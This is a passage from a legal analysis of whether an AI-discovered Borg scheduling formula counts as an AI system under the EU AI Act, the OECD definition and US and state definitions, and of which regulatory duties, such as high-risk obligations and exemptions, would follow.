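Paragraph 48 excludes "classical heuristics", which the Commission describes as ways of finding approximate solutions efficiently by applying predefined rules. Taken alone, that description fits the Borg rule, but the Commission contrasts such heuristics with data-driven learning. Its example is a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and judges each position with a scoring function, without any prior learning from data. The example would no longer fit if AlphaEvolve had found the scoring function by testing candidates on thousands of recorded games, even if the finished program were just as short. The same reasoning applies to the Borg rule, which AlphaEvolve found by testing candidates on recorded data.

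Recital 12 excludes only rules that people defined "solely". Google's engineers might argue that they, and not AlphaEvolve, defined the scheduling rule, because they supplied the starting heuristic, wrote the evaluator and approved the result. But approving a formula is different from devising it, and people make similar choices whenever they train a model, when they select the data, decide what counts as success and choose which version to release.

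Later editing can change how a system is classified. In Poretschkin's credit-scoring example, an expert who merges two income bands that the software created keeps most of the software's work, so the system stays at Level 3. If the expert replaces the bands with new ones instead, the data no longer influences that step. Renaming the misleading variables in the Borg function would be comparable to merging the bands. An engineer who studied the formula and then wrote a substantially different one might take the scheduler outside the definition, although it is unclear how different the new formula would have to be.

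### Hard cases

Small changes to how engineers obtained the rule help to show what the definition depends on. On Poretschkin's scale, five versions would rank roughly as follows:

| Rule in the scheduler | What the data determined | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The same seven lines, devised by an engineer | Nothing | 0 |
| An engineer's formula with one fitted constant | One number | 1 |
| The rule AlphaEvolve found | Probably which terms appear | Probably 3 |
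| A decision tree trained on Borg's logs | The tests, their order and their thresholds | 3 |
| NILAS | A large set of decision trees | 3 |

If an engineer had thought of the Borg formula without any automated search, it would be outside the Act because people alone would have defined the rule. A scheduler using the engineer's version would have the same code and make the same job placements as one using AlphaEvolve's, but only the scheduler with AlphaEvolve's version could be an AI system.

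Poretschkin reports a similar case from an actual experiment. Two workflows used the same public data on 150,000 borrowers to produce credit scorecards, which add up points for each fact about an applicant. In one workflow, software built decision trees to set the bands and then selected the features automatically. In the other, people did both by hand after looking at tables of statistics. For the number of payments that were 30 to 59 days late, both arrived at the same three bands: none, one, and two or more. The automated scorecard gave them 8, −13 and −28 points, and the manual one 8, −14 and −29. Poretschkin nevertheless puts the automated workflow at Level 3 and the manual one at Level 1, because both still used regression to fit the final model. The complete scorecards differed, since the software split income into eight bands and the people into five, but their accuracy was almost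 the same.

Laws often consider where something came from, so classifying identical programs differently is less strange than it may seem. Under copyright law, for example, copying a poem may infringe the author's rights, but independently writing the same poem does not. But in paragraph 61 of the guidelines, the Commission writes that classification should depend on a system's "specific architecture and functionality". By that standard, the two schedulers should be classified the same way.

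Classifying the scheduler by how its formula was found also creates a problem of proof, because an inspector who has only the code cannot tell where the formula came from. Google published the formula in May 2025, so an engineer at another company could copy it into a scheduler without running any search. If the formula's history makes Google's scheduler an AI system, the Act does not make clear whether the other company's scheduler would be one too. Recital 12 refers to who defined the rules, which suggests that it might be, but the other company may have no record of how AlphaEvolve found the formula.

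If the engineer writes the score as −(a + b + c(a/b + b/a)) and uses regression on Borg's logs to choose the constant *c*, the running rule contains a number learned from data, which AlphaEvolve's formula does not. The rule's legal status is still uncertain. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system*, reported that Commission departments disagreed about whether the Act should cover logistic regression, a standard method in credit scoring, and that the dispute delayed the guidelines.

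The disagreement continued after the text was published. Poretschkin describes two readings. Under one, paragraph 42 excludes regression models from the definition, while under the other, fitting a formula to data is enough to count as deriving it. ICCL argues that regression is excluded only when it assists optimisation, and remains covered when it helps to make decisions about people. The engineer's formula is used to make decisions about machines, so its status is unclear even under ICCL's interpretation. If the regression gave *c* = 1, the result would be identical to the Borg formula.

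Engineers could instead train a small decision tree on the same logs to predict which placements leave resources stranded. Learning from labelled examples is the Commission's first example of machine learning, and Poretschkin regards decision trees as clearly within the definition. The finished tree might nevertheless be 20 lines of fixed "if" statements that anyone could read, with no neural network and no adaptation after deployment.

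This case is the strongest support for including the Borg rule. It rules out several reasons for exempting the rule, such as that it is short, readable and fixed. The remaining difference is how the two are built. A tree-building algorithm adds one test at a time, choosing the split that best separates the examples, while AlphaEvolve scores whole programs. In both cases, software proposes a structure and data determine whether it is kept. Someone could still argue that tree-building is established machine learning and program search is not, but neither the Act nor the guidelines makes that distinction.

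NILAS, Google's other scheduling method, is an example of learned software in the same place. Ling and colleagues trained its model on about a million examples to predict how long a virtual machine will run, using details such as its size, location and project. Google periodically retrains the model on recent data. NILAS also updates its predictions while the virtual machines are running. For example, if machines of a certain type usually last either one day or one week, and one has already run for two days, the model should predict another five. NILAS favours servers whose virtual machines are likely to finish at about the same time, so that more servers become completely empty.

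NILAS therefore infers in both phases. Software derived its model from past data, and in use the model estimates something that is not given in any of its inputs. The AlphaEvolve formula only calculates how well a job's proportions match a machine's, so unlike NILAS, it does not qualify on an ordinary understanding of the word "infer".

Even NILAS might not be an AI system under the guidelines, because it closely resembles the Commission's satellite example. Both predict demand with machine learning and use the predictions to allocate a limited resource. A possible difference is that NILAS clearly outperformed the method it replaced, raising the share of empty servers by 2.3 to 9.2 percentage points. An authority that excluded NILAS anyway would almost certainly exclude the AlphaEvolve formula too, but a decision to include NILAS would leave the formula's status open.

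### Cases before the Court of Justice

The Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Court does not appear to have ruled on Article 3(1) yet, but a court in Sofia has sent it two cases that could involve the definition.

Case C-806/24 at the EU's Court of Justice began with a telephone company's claim against a customer over unpaid bills. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) explains that the customer considers the automatic calculation of fees to be automated decision-making under Article 86(1) of the AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Case C-245/25 concerns an expert's report in a dispute between two insurers. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026) describes software that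 simulates a road accident from data an expert enters. The Sofia court asks whether software that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence" can be a high-risk AI system. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists the case as pending.

Calculating a bill and simulating a collision may both involve only fixed formulas. A ruling on whether such programs are AI systems would therefore help classify the Borg rule, although AI is not known to have discovered the program in either case. The Court may not reach that question. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, argues that both references have structural problems and that their arguments under Article 86 cannot succeed for now. EU Law Radar also doubts that the accident software fits the high-risk category on a literal reading, because the category covers tools for judicial authorities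 and a court-appointed expert is not a judicial authority. The Court could decide the accident case on that basis without discussing what an AI system is.

### The stronger reading

As the text stands, the argument for treating the Borg rule as an AI system is somewhat stronger than the argument against. Recital 12 covers algorithms derived from data, and AlphaEvolve appears to have derived the rule that way. Excluding the rule requires a test that still covers a frozen decision tree, and the guidelines do not provide one. The best alternative argument against inclusion relies on the exclusion for optimisation, which fits a scheduler well but conflicts with the recital.

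The drafting history slightly weakens the argument for inclusion. Poretschkin recounts that the Commission's first draft had an annex of techniques that counted as AI, including general statistical and optimisation methods. Legislators removed the annex after critics complained that it would cover a great deal of conventional software. A court that gave weight to this history might hesitate to classify a seven-line formula as AI on the basis of the technique that produced it.

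Legislators may also have accepted a broad definition because they could limit the Act's burdens elsewhere. CMS's *"AI systems" within the meaning of the AI Act*, another law firm's commentary, explains that the Act filters systems mainly by their level of risk. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. A broad interpretation is easier to accept because calling the scheduler an AI system would not by itself impose the high-risk duties. Linklaters considers the question largely academic outside the regulated uses.

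In *Pinning Down an Octopus*, Tomić and Štimac (2025) argue that the definition mainly establishes which systems regulators have authority over, and that effective regulation needs something more specific. They propose that regulators examine a product's decision model, data and interface separately. Under this approach, a reviewer of the Borg rule would focus on the formula and the workload snapshots, and could examine both without first deciding whether the scheduler is AI.

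One national authority could reasonably follow the Commission's satellite example and treat the scheduler as ordinary software, while another could rely on recital 12 and classify the same code as an AI system. Only the Court of Justice could settle the disagreement.

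## How other definitions of AI treat the same program

Outside the EU, definitions of AI mostly depend on how a program was made, what it does when it runs, or what decision it affects. Whether the Borg rule counts as AI depends on which of these criteria a definition uses. The example is again the simplified scheduler, which uses the rule but contains no learned model.

### Definitions that include the building phase

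The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, revised its definition of an AI system in 2023, and the EU adopted much of the wording. *What is AI?* sets out the main points of the OECD's 2024 memorandum explaining the definition, which resolve much of what remains disputed under EU law. Inferring "how to generate outputs" also refers to the building phase, when developers or their tools derive a model from data, "manually or automatically". A model is the core component a system uses to turn inputs into outputs, which is a fair description of a formula that turns four numbers into a score.

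The memorandum also covers symbolic AI, which relies on explicit descriptions, generated by people or machines, of variables and how they relate. One of its examples is decision-tree learning. The Borg formula has four explicit variables, and AlphaEvolve generated the rule for combining them. The scheduler is therefore covered, even though its formula is ordinary arithmetic. Symbolic systems "typically" use logic or probability, which allows for exceptions, and the OECD intends the definition to include simple systems.

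It is less clear whether the OECD definition covers a scheduler if an engineer devised the same seven lines. The word "manually" is a reason to include it. However, the OECD attributes the intelligence of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, partly to the engineers who gave it the rules and largely to its ability to reason about future moves. An engineer's scheduling formula does no comparable reasoning, so almost all the intelligence would be the engineer's.

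Specialists disagree about how far the definition extends to hand-written rules. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026) collects expert commentaries on the most influential legal definitions. In one, the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell argues that the definition wrongly excludes rule-based programs such as ELIZA, an early chatbot, because they cannot be said to "infer". Mitchell also considers the definition too broad, because it would include a traditional weather forecast calculated from physics equations. If it includes such a forecast, it probably includes the engineer's formula too.

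The OECD acknowledges that its definition is broad and suggests that extra criteria may be needed to narrow it for a particular use. It also warns that a simple system can still pose risks, although its safety may be easier to check.

California's general definition, adopted in 2024 through Assembly Bill 2885, closely follows the OECD's. It also refers to a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, but the statute does not specify whether this includes inference during the building phase. The scheduler is probably covered, since a court that followed the OECD's explanation would include it, though a court that looked only at the running program might not.

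### Definitions based on what a program does

Congress has passed two general definitions of AI. The newer one, in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the U.S. Code (2024), covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, which fits the scheduler. Under this definition, AI systems also perceive their environments, "abstract such perceptions into models through analysis in an automated manner", and use those models to formulate options.

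Reading the free CPU and memory on each machine could count as perceiving a virtual environment, and a ranked list of machines is a set of options. The hard part is the requirement to abstract perceptions into models, which one could read in three ways:

- The system must build a model while it runs. The scheduler fails this test, because it only applies a finished formula. But a frozen spam filter would fail too, and Congress is unlikely to have meant to exclude so much machine learning.
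- The building phase counts. AlphaEvolve's use of workload snapshots might then be the required analysis. This reading keeps the spam filter, but section 9401(3) does not mention a building phase and describes the abstraction as something the AI system does.
- Any internal summary of the environment counts as a model. A table of each machine's free capacity might then be enough, which would bring in ordinary schedulers that have nothing to do with AI.

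None of these readings is very satisfactory, so the scheduler's status is unclear. In a commentary for Cavello and colleagues, Nathan Walker praises the definition for not naming particular techniques but proposes several updates, including references to generated content and adaptation after deployment. Walker's version would keep the abstraction requirement, so the scheduler's status would remain unclear.

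In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in most official documents. The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the meaning in section 9401(3), so the scheduler's classification stays the same. But the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition reflecting the abilities of "today's frontier systems". Such a definition could easily exclude a seven-line formula. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that only Congress can change the statute and that the order does not say whether the proposal will be public. The deadline has passed, and no proposal appears to have been published.

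The older federal definition, from the defence authorisation act for 2019, gives five descriptions of AI, and a system needs to meet only one. The scheduler would most easily fit the description of a system that "performs tasks under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight". Nobody knows exactly which jobs will arrive next, and nobody approves each placement. Engineers do monitor the scheduler as a whole, which could count as significant oversight, but the act doesn't define how much is significant. Read literally, the definition probably covers the scheduler.

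A scheduler that used best fit would qualify in the same way, so this result does not depend on the use of AlphaEvolve. Mark Dalton, another contributor to the handbook edited by Cavello and colleagues, explains that Congress wrote the definition to help the Department of Defense coordinate and fund its AI work. A broad definition is useful for that purpose, but Dalton warns that it may also include conventional automation and works badly where regulators need precision.

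ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terminology, is broader still. It defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. An accompanying note allows, but does not require, the use of AI techniques to develop a model. Read literally, the definition covers the scheduler whether a person or an AI wrote its formula.

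South Korea's AI Basic Act, which came into force in January 2026, defines AI as the electronic implementation of human mental abilities such as learning, reasoning, perception, judgement and understanding language. The scheduler does not learn or use language, and it is debatable whether ranking machines with a formula amounts to judgement. Its status under the Act is unclear, but the case for counting it as AI is weaker than under the OECD definition.

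### The federal exclusion for human-defined rules

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), covers federal agencies' own use of AI. It adopts the 2019 defence act's definition of AI but excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". It also warns agencies not to treat any system as too simple to count as AI.

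The memorandum still appears to be in force. ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring* describes guidance from August 2026 that relies on it. The Department of Homeland Security updated its AI policy in September, and FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* reports that the new provisions on sharing AI code and models follow the memorandum.

The memorandum does not apply to Google's private operations, but it could matter if a federal agency used the scheduler in its own data centre. If an engineer had written the formula, the scheduler would meet the defence act's definition, read literally, but the exclusion would then remove it. If AlphaEvolve had written the formula, the exclusion would not apply, because a machine would have defined part of the system's behaviour. The formula's simplicity would not exempt the scheduler either. The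 memorandum therefore probably covers AlphaEvolve's version but not the engineer's, even though the code is the same.

If "human-defined" means typed by a person, the exclusion would not apply to routine code from a chatbot, such as the invoice macro discussed earlier. If it means that a person chose the rule, the exclusion would apply to the macro, because the office worker chose its rule and the chatbot only put it into code. It would not apply to the Borg scheduling rule, which AlphaEvolve apparently came up with itself. OMB does not explain which meaning it intended.

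OMB applies its requirements only to the functions that implement or rely on AI, not to the whole information system around them. Here, they would apply to the ranking step and anything that depends on it, but not to an unrelated billing program on the same machines. The memorandum also borrows a separate definition of an "AI system" from the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. That definition includes "static" machine-learning algorithms, so a model does not have to keep learning to qualify. But it excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. An agency that rents computing from a cloud provider might argue that a discovered scheduling rule inside the service falls under this exception.

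Agencies can avoid some of these disputes when they compile their public lists of AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) advises them to "err on the side of inclusion" if they are unsure. An agency that knew where the scheduling formula came from would therefore have good reason to list it.

Walker argues that OMB should have used the newer definition in section 9401(3). If it had, the exclusion would still apply to the engineer's version, but the abstraction requirement would make it unclear whether AlphaEvolve's version counted as AI.

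### Definitions based on the decision

The definition of AI in Colorado's 2024 AI Act was close to the OECD's and probably covered the scheduler, but the act's main duties applied only to "high-risk" systems that influenced important decisions about people. In May 2026, the state replaced the act with a law that regulates certain decisions and, as the National Law Review notes, avoids the term "artificial intelligence". *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives the new law's start date as January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

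The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to "automated decision-making technology", which it defines as technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce an output, such as a ranking or score, for use in a decision about an individual. The Borg rule scores machines. Even if Borg records who submitted each job, and that counts as personal data, choosing a machine is not a decision about that person, so the law does not cover the scheduler.

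The result changes if someone uses the same seven lines to choose workers. Suppose a staffing agency in Colorado has a temporary job that needs 4 day hours and 4 night hours. The agency replaces CPU with day hours and memory with night hours, then ranks workers by their availability. A worker with 8 day hours and 8 night hours free scores −3. A worker with 40 day hours and 5 night hours free scores about −9 and loses the job, even though they could have done it.

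The formula now uses personal data to help decide who gets work, and employment is one of the areas the Colorado law covers. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking people. The agency's program meets both conditions, and would do so whether AlphaEvolve or an engineer had devised the formula.

Colorado's law does consider technique to some extent. It excludes a list of ordinary tools, which, in the firm's summary, includes spreadsheets without machine learning. If the staffing agency typed the formula into a spreadsheet, it might claim this exclusion. The question would then be whether a spreadsheet "without machine learning" can contain a formula that an AI search discovered. The agency would have a reasonable argument, since the formula contains no machine learning, but it would be odd if moving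 the same calculation into a spreadsheet removed the worker's protection.

California's privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decisions in 2025. They cover technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. Their main duties apply to significant decisions in areas such as employment, housing and credit. The rules don't cover the Borg scheduler, for the same reason that Colorado's law doesn't. They cover the worker-ranking program if the staffing agency simply follows its ranking, but not if a manager who understands the scores considers other information and has the authority to choose somebody else. Colorado's law also covers technology that only assists a decision.

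Canada's federal government takes a similar approach to its own decisions. According to Cavello and colleagues, its directive covers any technology that assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers, and its list of techniques includes "rules-based systems". A fixed formula that a department used to assess benefit applications could therefore qualify, even if an official wrote it. The scheduler is probably not covered, because placing jobs on machines does not replace an official's judgement in any ordinary sense.

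### The same seven lines under each test

The table compares the discovered rule in the scheduler with an identical rule written by an engineer and with the same discovered rule used to choose workers. For the budget office's memorandum, it assumes the user is a federal agency.

| Definition | Main test | Discovered rule, choosing machines | Engineer's identical rule, choosing machines | Discovered rule, choosing workers |
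|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2023 | How it was made and what it does | Covered | Unclear | Covered |
| California's general definition | What it does, perhaps how it was made | Probably covered | Unclear | Probably covered |
| OMB memorandum | How it was made and what it does | Probably covered | Not covered | Probably covered |
| 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | What it does | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| 2019 defence act | What it does | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |
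| ISO/IEC 22989 | What it does | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | What it does | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Colorado's 2026 law | What decision it affects | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| California's automated-decision rules | What decision it affects | Not covered | Not covered | Covered unless a person has a real say |

Only the budget office's memorandum clearly separates the discovered rule from an identical one written by an engineer. The best argument for such a test is that it identifies software whose contents somebody kept because they scored well on data rather than because an engineer had a reason for them. This is true of both trained networks and discovered formulas, however different they look. A regulator applying the test also knows to ask for the evaluator and the search record.

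If a definition tests what a program does, an inspector can apply it without knowing the program's history. Two companies that run the same code get the same answer, and neither can change it by losing its records. Lawmakers could also choose a behaviour that makes a practical difference. The OECD points out that when a system adapts after deployment, earlier safety checks may no longer hold. Lawmakers who limited a definition to such systems would have a sensible reason to leave out a fixed rule like Borg's. None of the definitions in the table is limited in this way, and the broad ones include a lot of ordinary software.

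Tests based on the decision are best at protecting individuals. A worker who loses a job because of a bad formula is no better off if a person wrote it. These tests also need less revision as technology changes. Cavello and colleagues note that after ChatGPT appeared, policymakers moved to revise definitions based on capabilities, while definitions based on decisions needed no update. But this approach works poorly for infrastructure. A bad scheduling rule could slow services that millions of people use without making a decision about any of them, and neither Colorado's law nor California's automated-decision rules would apply.

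A definition can also combine the tests. Besides its general definition of AI, California's Assembly Bill 2885 defines an "automated decision system" for an inventory of high-risk systems in state government. The system must derive from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, and its output must assist or replace human decisions and materially affect people. If a state agency used AlphaEvolve's formula to choose workers, the system would probably meet this definition. The same formula in a scheduler would not, because it would make no such decision about people. A formula written by an engineer would not meet the definition even if it were used to choose workers, unless the engineer had found it through data analysis.

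## What legal duties would follow from classification

Even if the Borg scheduler is an AI system, the AI Act imposes almost no duties on Google for running it. The Act's duties depend mainly on what people use a system for, and the Act does not treat saving computing capacity as dangerous. A similar formula that scored borrowers would carry many duties, and it would matter a great deal whether a search system or an analyst had devised it.

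### The tiers of the AI Act

The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers. Article 5 bans a few practices. Article 6 defines high-risk systems, which are subject to most of the duties. Article 50 requires transparency, such as companies telling people when they are talking to a chatbot. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) labels the fourth tier, which covers everything else, minimal or no risk and "not regulated".

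The scheduler is not a banned system. It also does not interact with people or generate content for them, so it belongs in the lowest tier unless it is high-risk.

Article 4 of the AI Act, on AI literacy, applies to every provider and deployer of AI systems. A provider develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer uses one. Google would be both. The European Commission therefore slightly overstates the case when it writes, in paragraph 63 of its guidelines on the definition, that the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements. Until July 2026, companies had to ensure that their staff understood the AI systems they worked with. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, they now only have to take measures to support that understanding. Cooley (2026), another law firm, puts more weight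 on the role the amendment gives the Commission and national governments. For Google, the duty might amount to some training for the engineers who run Borg.

The high-risk tier is far more demanding. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a provider must assess and reduce the system's risks, write detailed technical documentation, show that the system conforms to the Act and register it in an EU database, all before anyone uses it. Deployers must inform people affected by the system's decisions and assign competent staff to oversee it. Documentation is harder to compile after development, so a company that expected a discovered program to be high-risk would need to keep the evaluator, the test results and the search record from the start.

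The Act's data quality rules, which are among the high-risk duties, fit discovered programs badly. They apply in full only to systems built by training a model, and for other systems they cover only the test data. Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text defines training data as data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", and the Borg formula has none. If a formula like it were high-risk, the rules might cover the held-out workloads but not the snapshots that shaped the formula. The documentation rules would partly make up for this, because they require a provider to describe how it developed the system, including any outside tools it used.

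### Safety components in data centres

The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk in two ways. The first applies to products that already need safety approval from an independent body, such as certain lifts and medical devices, and a company's internal scheduler is not such a product. The second applies to uses listed in Annex III. Only point 2 of that list could plausibly cover Borg. It concerns safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

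The most detailed guidance on this entry is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which came out in May. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version. Under the draft, a system in a data centre has to meet three conditions:

- The infrastructure must be necessary for an essential service. Cloud computing and data-centre services are both on the list.
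- A national government must have identified the operator as a critical entity under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, an EU law on protecting essential services. Operators do not have to tell their software suppliers that they have this status, so outsiders may not know whether Google has it.
- The system must be a safety component.

The last condition is the hardest for the Borg rule to meet. Under the definition as amended in July 2026, a safety component is one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people's health and safety, or property. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text, a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce such risks. The Borg rule is intended to leave fewer resources stranded.

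The Commission would exclude systems that are "merely supportive, informational, organisational or optimisation-oriented". It gives the example, taken from recital 55 of the Act, of an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, which is high-risk. Systems that optimise a network or predict its load are not, and a scheduler resembles those much more closely. Recital 55 also describes safety components as unnecessary for the infrastructure to function. That is true of a fire alarm but not of a scheduler, since Borg cannot place jobs without some way of choosing a machine.

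The other half of the definition, which covers dangerous failures, is harder to rule out. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a legal commentary, gives an example from the product route. Software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently is a safety component, even if its maker describes it only as an efficiency feature, because a failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. A program meant to improve efficiency can therefore still fall in the high-risk tier.

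A bad scheduling rule could also hurt someone indirectly. Suppose a hospital keeps its patient records on Google's cloud. If the rule stranded so much capacity that the hospital's software could not restart after a crash, doctors might miss something important.

For infrastructure, however, the Commission wants a more direct connection. A system would count as a safety component only if it performs one of six functions, such as detecting danger, preventing physical harm or supervising another safety system. The draft focuses on protecting the infrastructure's physical integrity. Its discussion of traffic software treats an effect on the availability of services as insufficient, and in the hospital example the data centre would be undamaged.

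One objection is that this reading largely removes the second half of the definition, which covers components whose failure would be dangerous even if they have no safety function. The Commission also acknowledges that legislators listed critical infrastructure partly because failures could cause "appreciable disruptions" to social and economic life, and a long cloud outage would do that without damaging any machines. The Commission's best answer is recital 55, which describes these components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people. A court might give dangerous failures more weight than the draft does, but it would still have to accept a long chain of events between a poor choice of machine and an injured patient. The Borg rule therefore probably stays outside the high-risk tier.

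### A change of function that would bring the rule in

The rule would become a safety component only if it had a protective purpose. For example, engineers could use its scores to decide which racks to shut down first when cooling fails in part of a data centre, replacing free memory in the formula with the extra heat each rack can take before it is damaged. The rule's purpose would then be to prevent damage to property, and it would match the Commission's example of a system that triggers a safe stop in dangerous conditions.

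The argument would be weaker if a separate switch would cut the power to overheating machines anyway, because the draft guidelines take backup systems into account. If engineers used the adapted formula on ordinary days to save electricity by sending jobs to cooler racks, it would be an optimisation rule again, even with the same code, because its intended purpose would be different. The European Commission would establish that purpose from the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

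### Start dates and systems already in service

Legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products to 2 August 2028. One reason was a shortage of technical standards that companies could follow to show compliance. The European Parliament reports that by October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published.

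*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that the high-risk duties will not apply to systems in use before 2 December 2027 unless they undergo "significant changes in their design". Systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Commission's draft guidelines still give the old cut-off of 2 August 2026 for existing systems, although they mention the postponement one paragraph earlier. The Borg rule was in production well before either cut-off.

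Google might lose this protection if it ran AlphaEvolve again in 2028 and replaced the formula. The Act's preamble treats a significant design change as equivalent to a "substantial modification", which includes an unplanned change that affects whether a system still meets the high-risk requirements. A formula with different terms would probably count, because nobody could assume that the old accuracy and robustness results still applied, but renaming the two misleading variables would not. Search systems make it easy to replace formulas, so companies that use them for high-risk purposes could lose the protection sooner than companies that maintain their rules by hand.

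### The research exemptions

Two exemptions in Article 2 protect research, but neither would cover the live scheduler. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models, "including their output", developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. AlphaEvolve is now a commercial product and the Borg rule helps run a business, so research is not the sole purpose of either, though Google might describe the rule as the output of a research project. FunSearch's packing rules, which nobody is known to have deployed, fit this exemption better.

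Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a system reaches the market or enters service, which would cover the search and the simulator tests. The exemption ends once a company starts using the system for its intended purpose in the EU, because the Act counts a company's own use as putting a system into service. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. If Google first tried the rule on a few live cells in Europe, the exemption would not apply, because the trial would be either a real-world test or the start of service.

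Losing the exemption makes very little difference to Google, because few legal duties apply to its scheduler anyway. It would matter more to a lender that tested an AI-discovered credit rule on real applicants.

### Duties on AlphaEvolve and Gemini

Gemini, the language model behind AlphaEvolve, is a general-purpose AI model, and a separate chapter of the Act has applied to such models since August 2025. Google must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which very likely include Gemini, must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms from a model's advanced capabilities.

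A voluntary code of practice describes these duties in more detail. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how the code has a company divide responsibility for systemic risks into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. These duties all concern Gemini itself, and none requires Google to test a formula that Gemini helped write.

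As Cooley explains, the July amendments gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive power to supervise most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company. That probably includes AlphaEvolve, which is built on Gemini. The scheduler is less likely to count as "built on" Gemini, because it never calls the model. A national authority would normally supervise a customer's discovered program.

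The wide range of uses for Google's AlphaEvolve is a weak argument for classifying it as a high-risk system. If a company presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. A bank could use AlphaEvolve to find a credit-scoring rule, but only the finished rule would evaluate borrowers, after the search has ended. The Commission does treat several AI components as one system when their joint outputs influence a decision about an individual, to stop companies from avoiding the rules by splitting a system up. But applying this to a search that ended months earlier would also make the software used to train any credit model part of a high-risk system.

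The labelling duty in Article 50(2) comes closest to applying to the program itself. It requires systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark their output in a machine-readable way. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The Act does not specify whether source code counts as text. If code does count, AlphaEvolve's programs might have to carry a mark, which would help an inspector who has only the code. But a mark in a comment could easily be lost when an engineer translated the program into another language, and it would not show how well anyone had tested the program.

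Responsibility for the program mostly falls on whoever puts it into service. A bank that used AlphaEvolve to find a credit rule would be the provider of the resulting scoring system, and would have to carry out the risk assessment and write the documentation. Article 25(4) requires a supplier of tools for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs. For a program found with AlphaEvolve, that could include the record of the search. Google would have no such obligation if the customer's program were an ordinary scheduler.

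### Credit scores, work shifts and power grids

Suppose a lender, a warehouse operator and an electricity network operator each run AlphaEvolve on their own records and get a short, fixed formula. Suppose also that the resulting programs count as AI systems, which is somewhat more likely than not, and that a formula devised by a person alone does not.

The lender's formula adds the share of income an applicant spends on debt payments to twice the share of past payments they missed. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.5. An applicant who spends 600 of their 2,000 euros a month on debt payments and has missed one payment in 20 scores 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 and gets the loan.

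Point 5(b) of Annex III covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or give them a credit score. The Commission would include a credit agency that produces scores for others to use, and a system is still covered even if a person makes the final decision. Article 6(3) exempts some systems with narrow or preparatory tasks from the high-risk tier, but not those that profile people. This formula profiles people because it uses personal data to assess their finances. It would not be covered if the lender used it only to score companies, detect fraud or decide on special loans for holidays.

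From December 2027, the AI Act would require a lender introducing this formula to test its accuracy and robustness, keep records and arrange human oversight. It would require none of this if an analyst had devised the same formula from experience, even though applicants would get the same answers.

The warehouse uses the Borg formula to assign shifts to its employees based on which day and night hours they have free, much as the staffing agency did in the Colorado example. Point 4(b) of Annex III covers systems that allocate tasks based on "individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". The Commission does not count the availability that workers enter in a scheduling tool among these, so this version is probably not high-risk. It might become high-risk if it significantly changed somebody's regular hours, because that would affect the terms of their employment.

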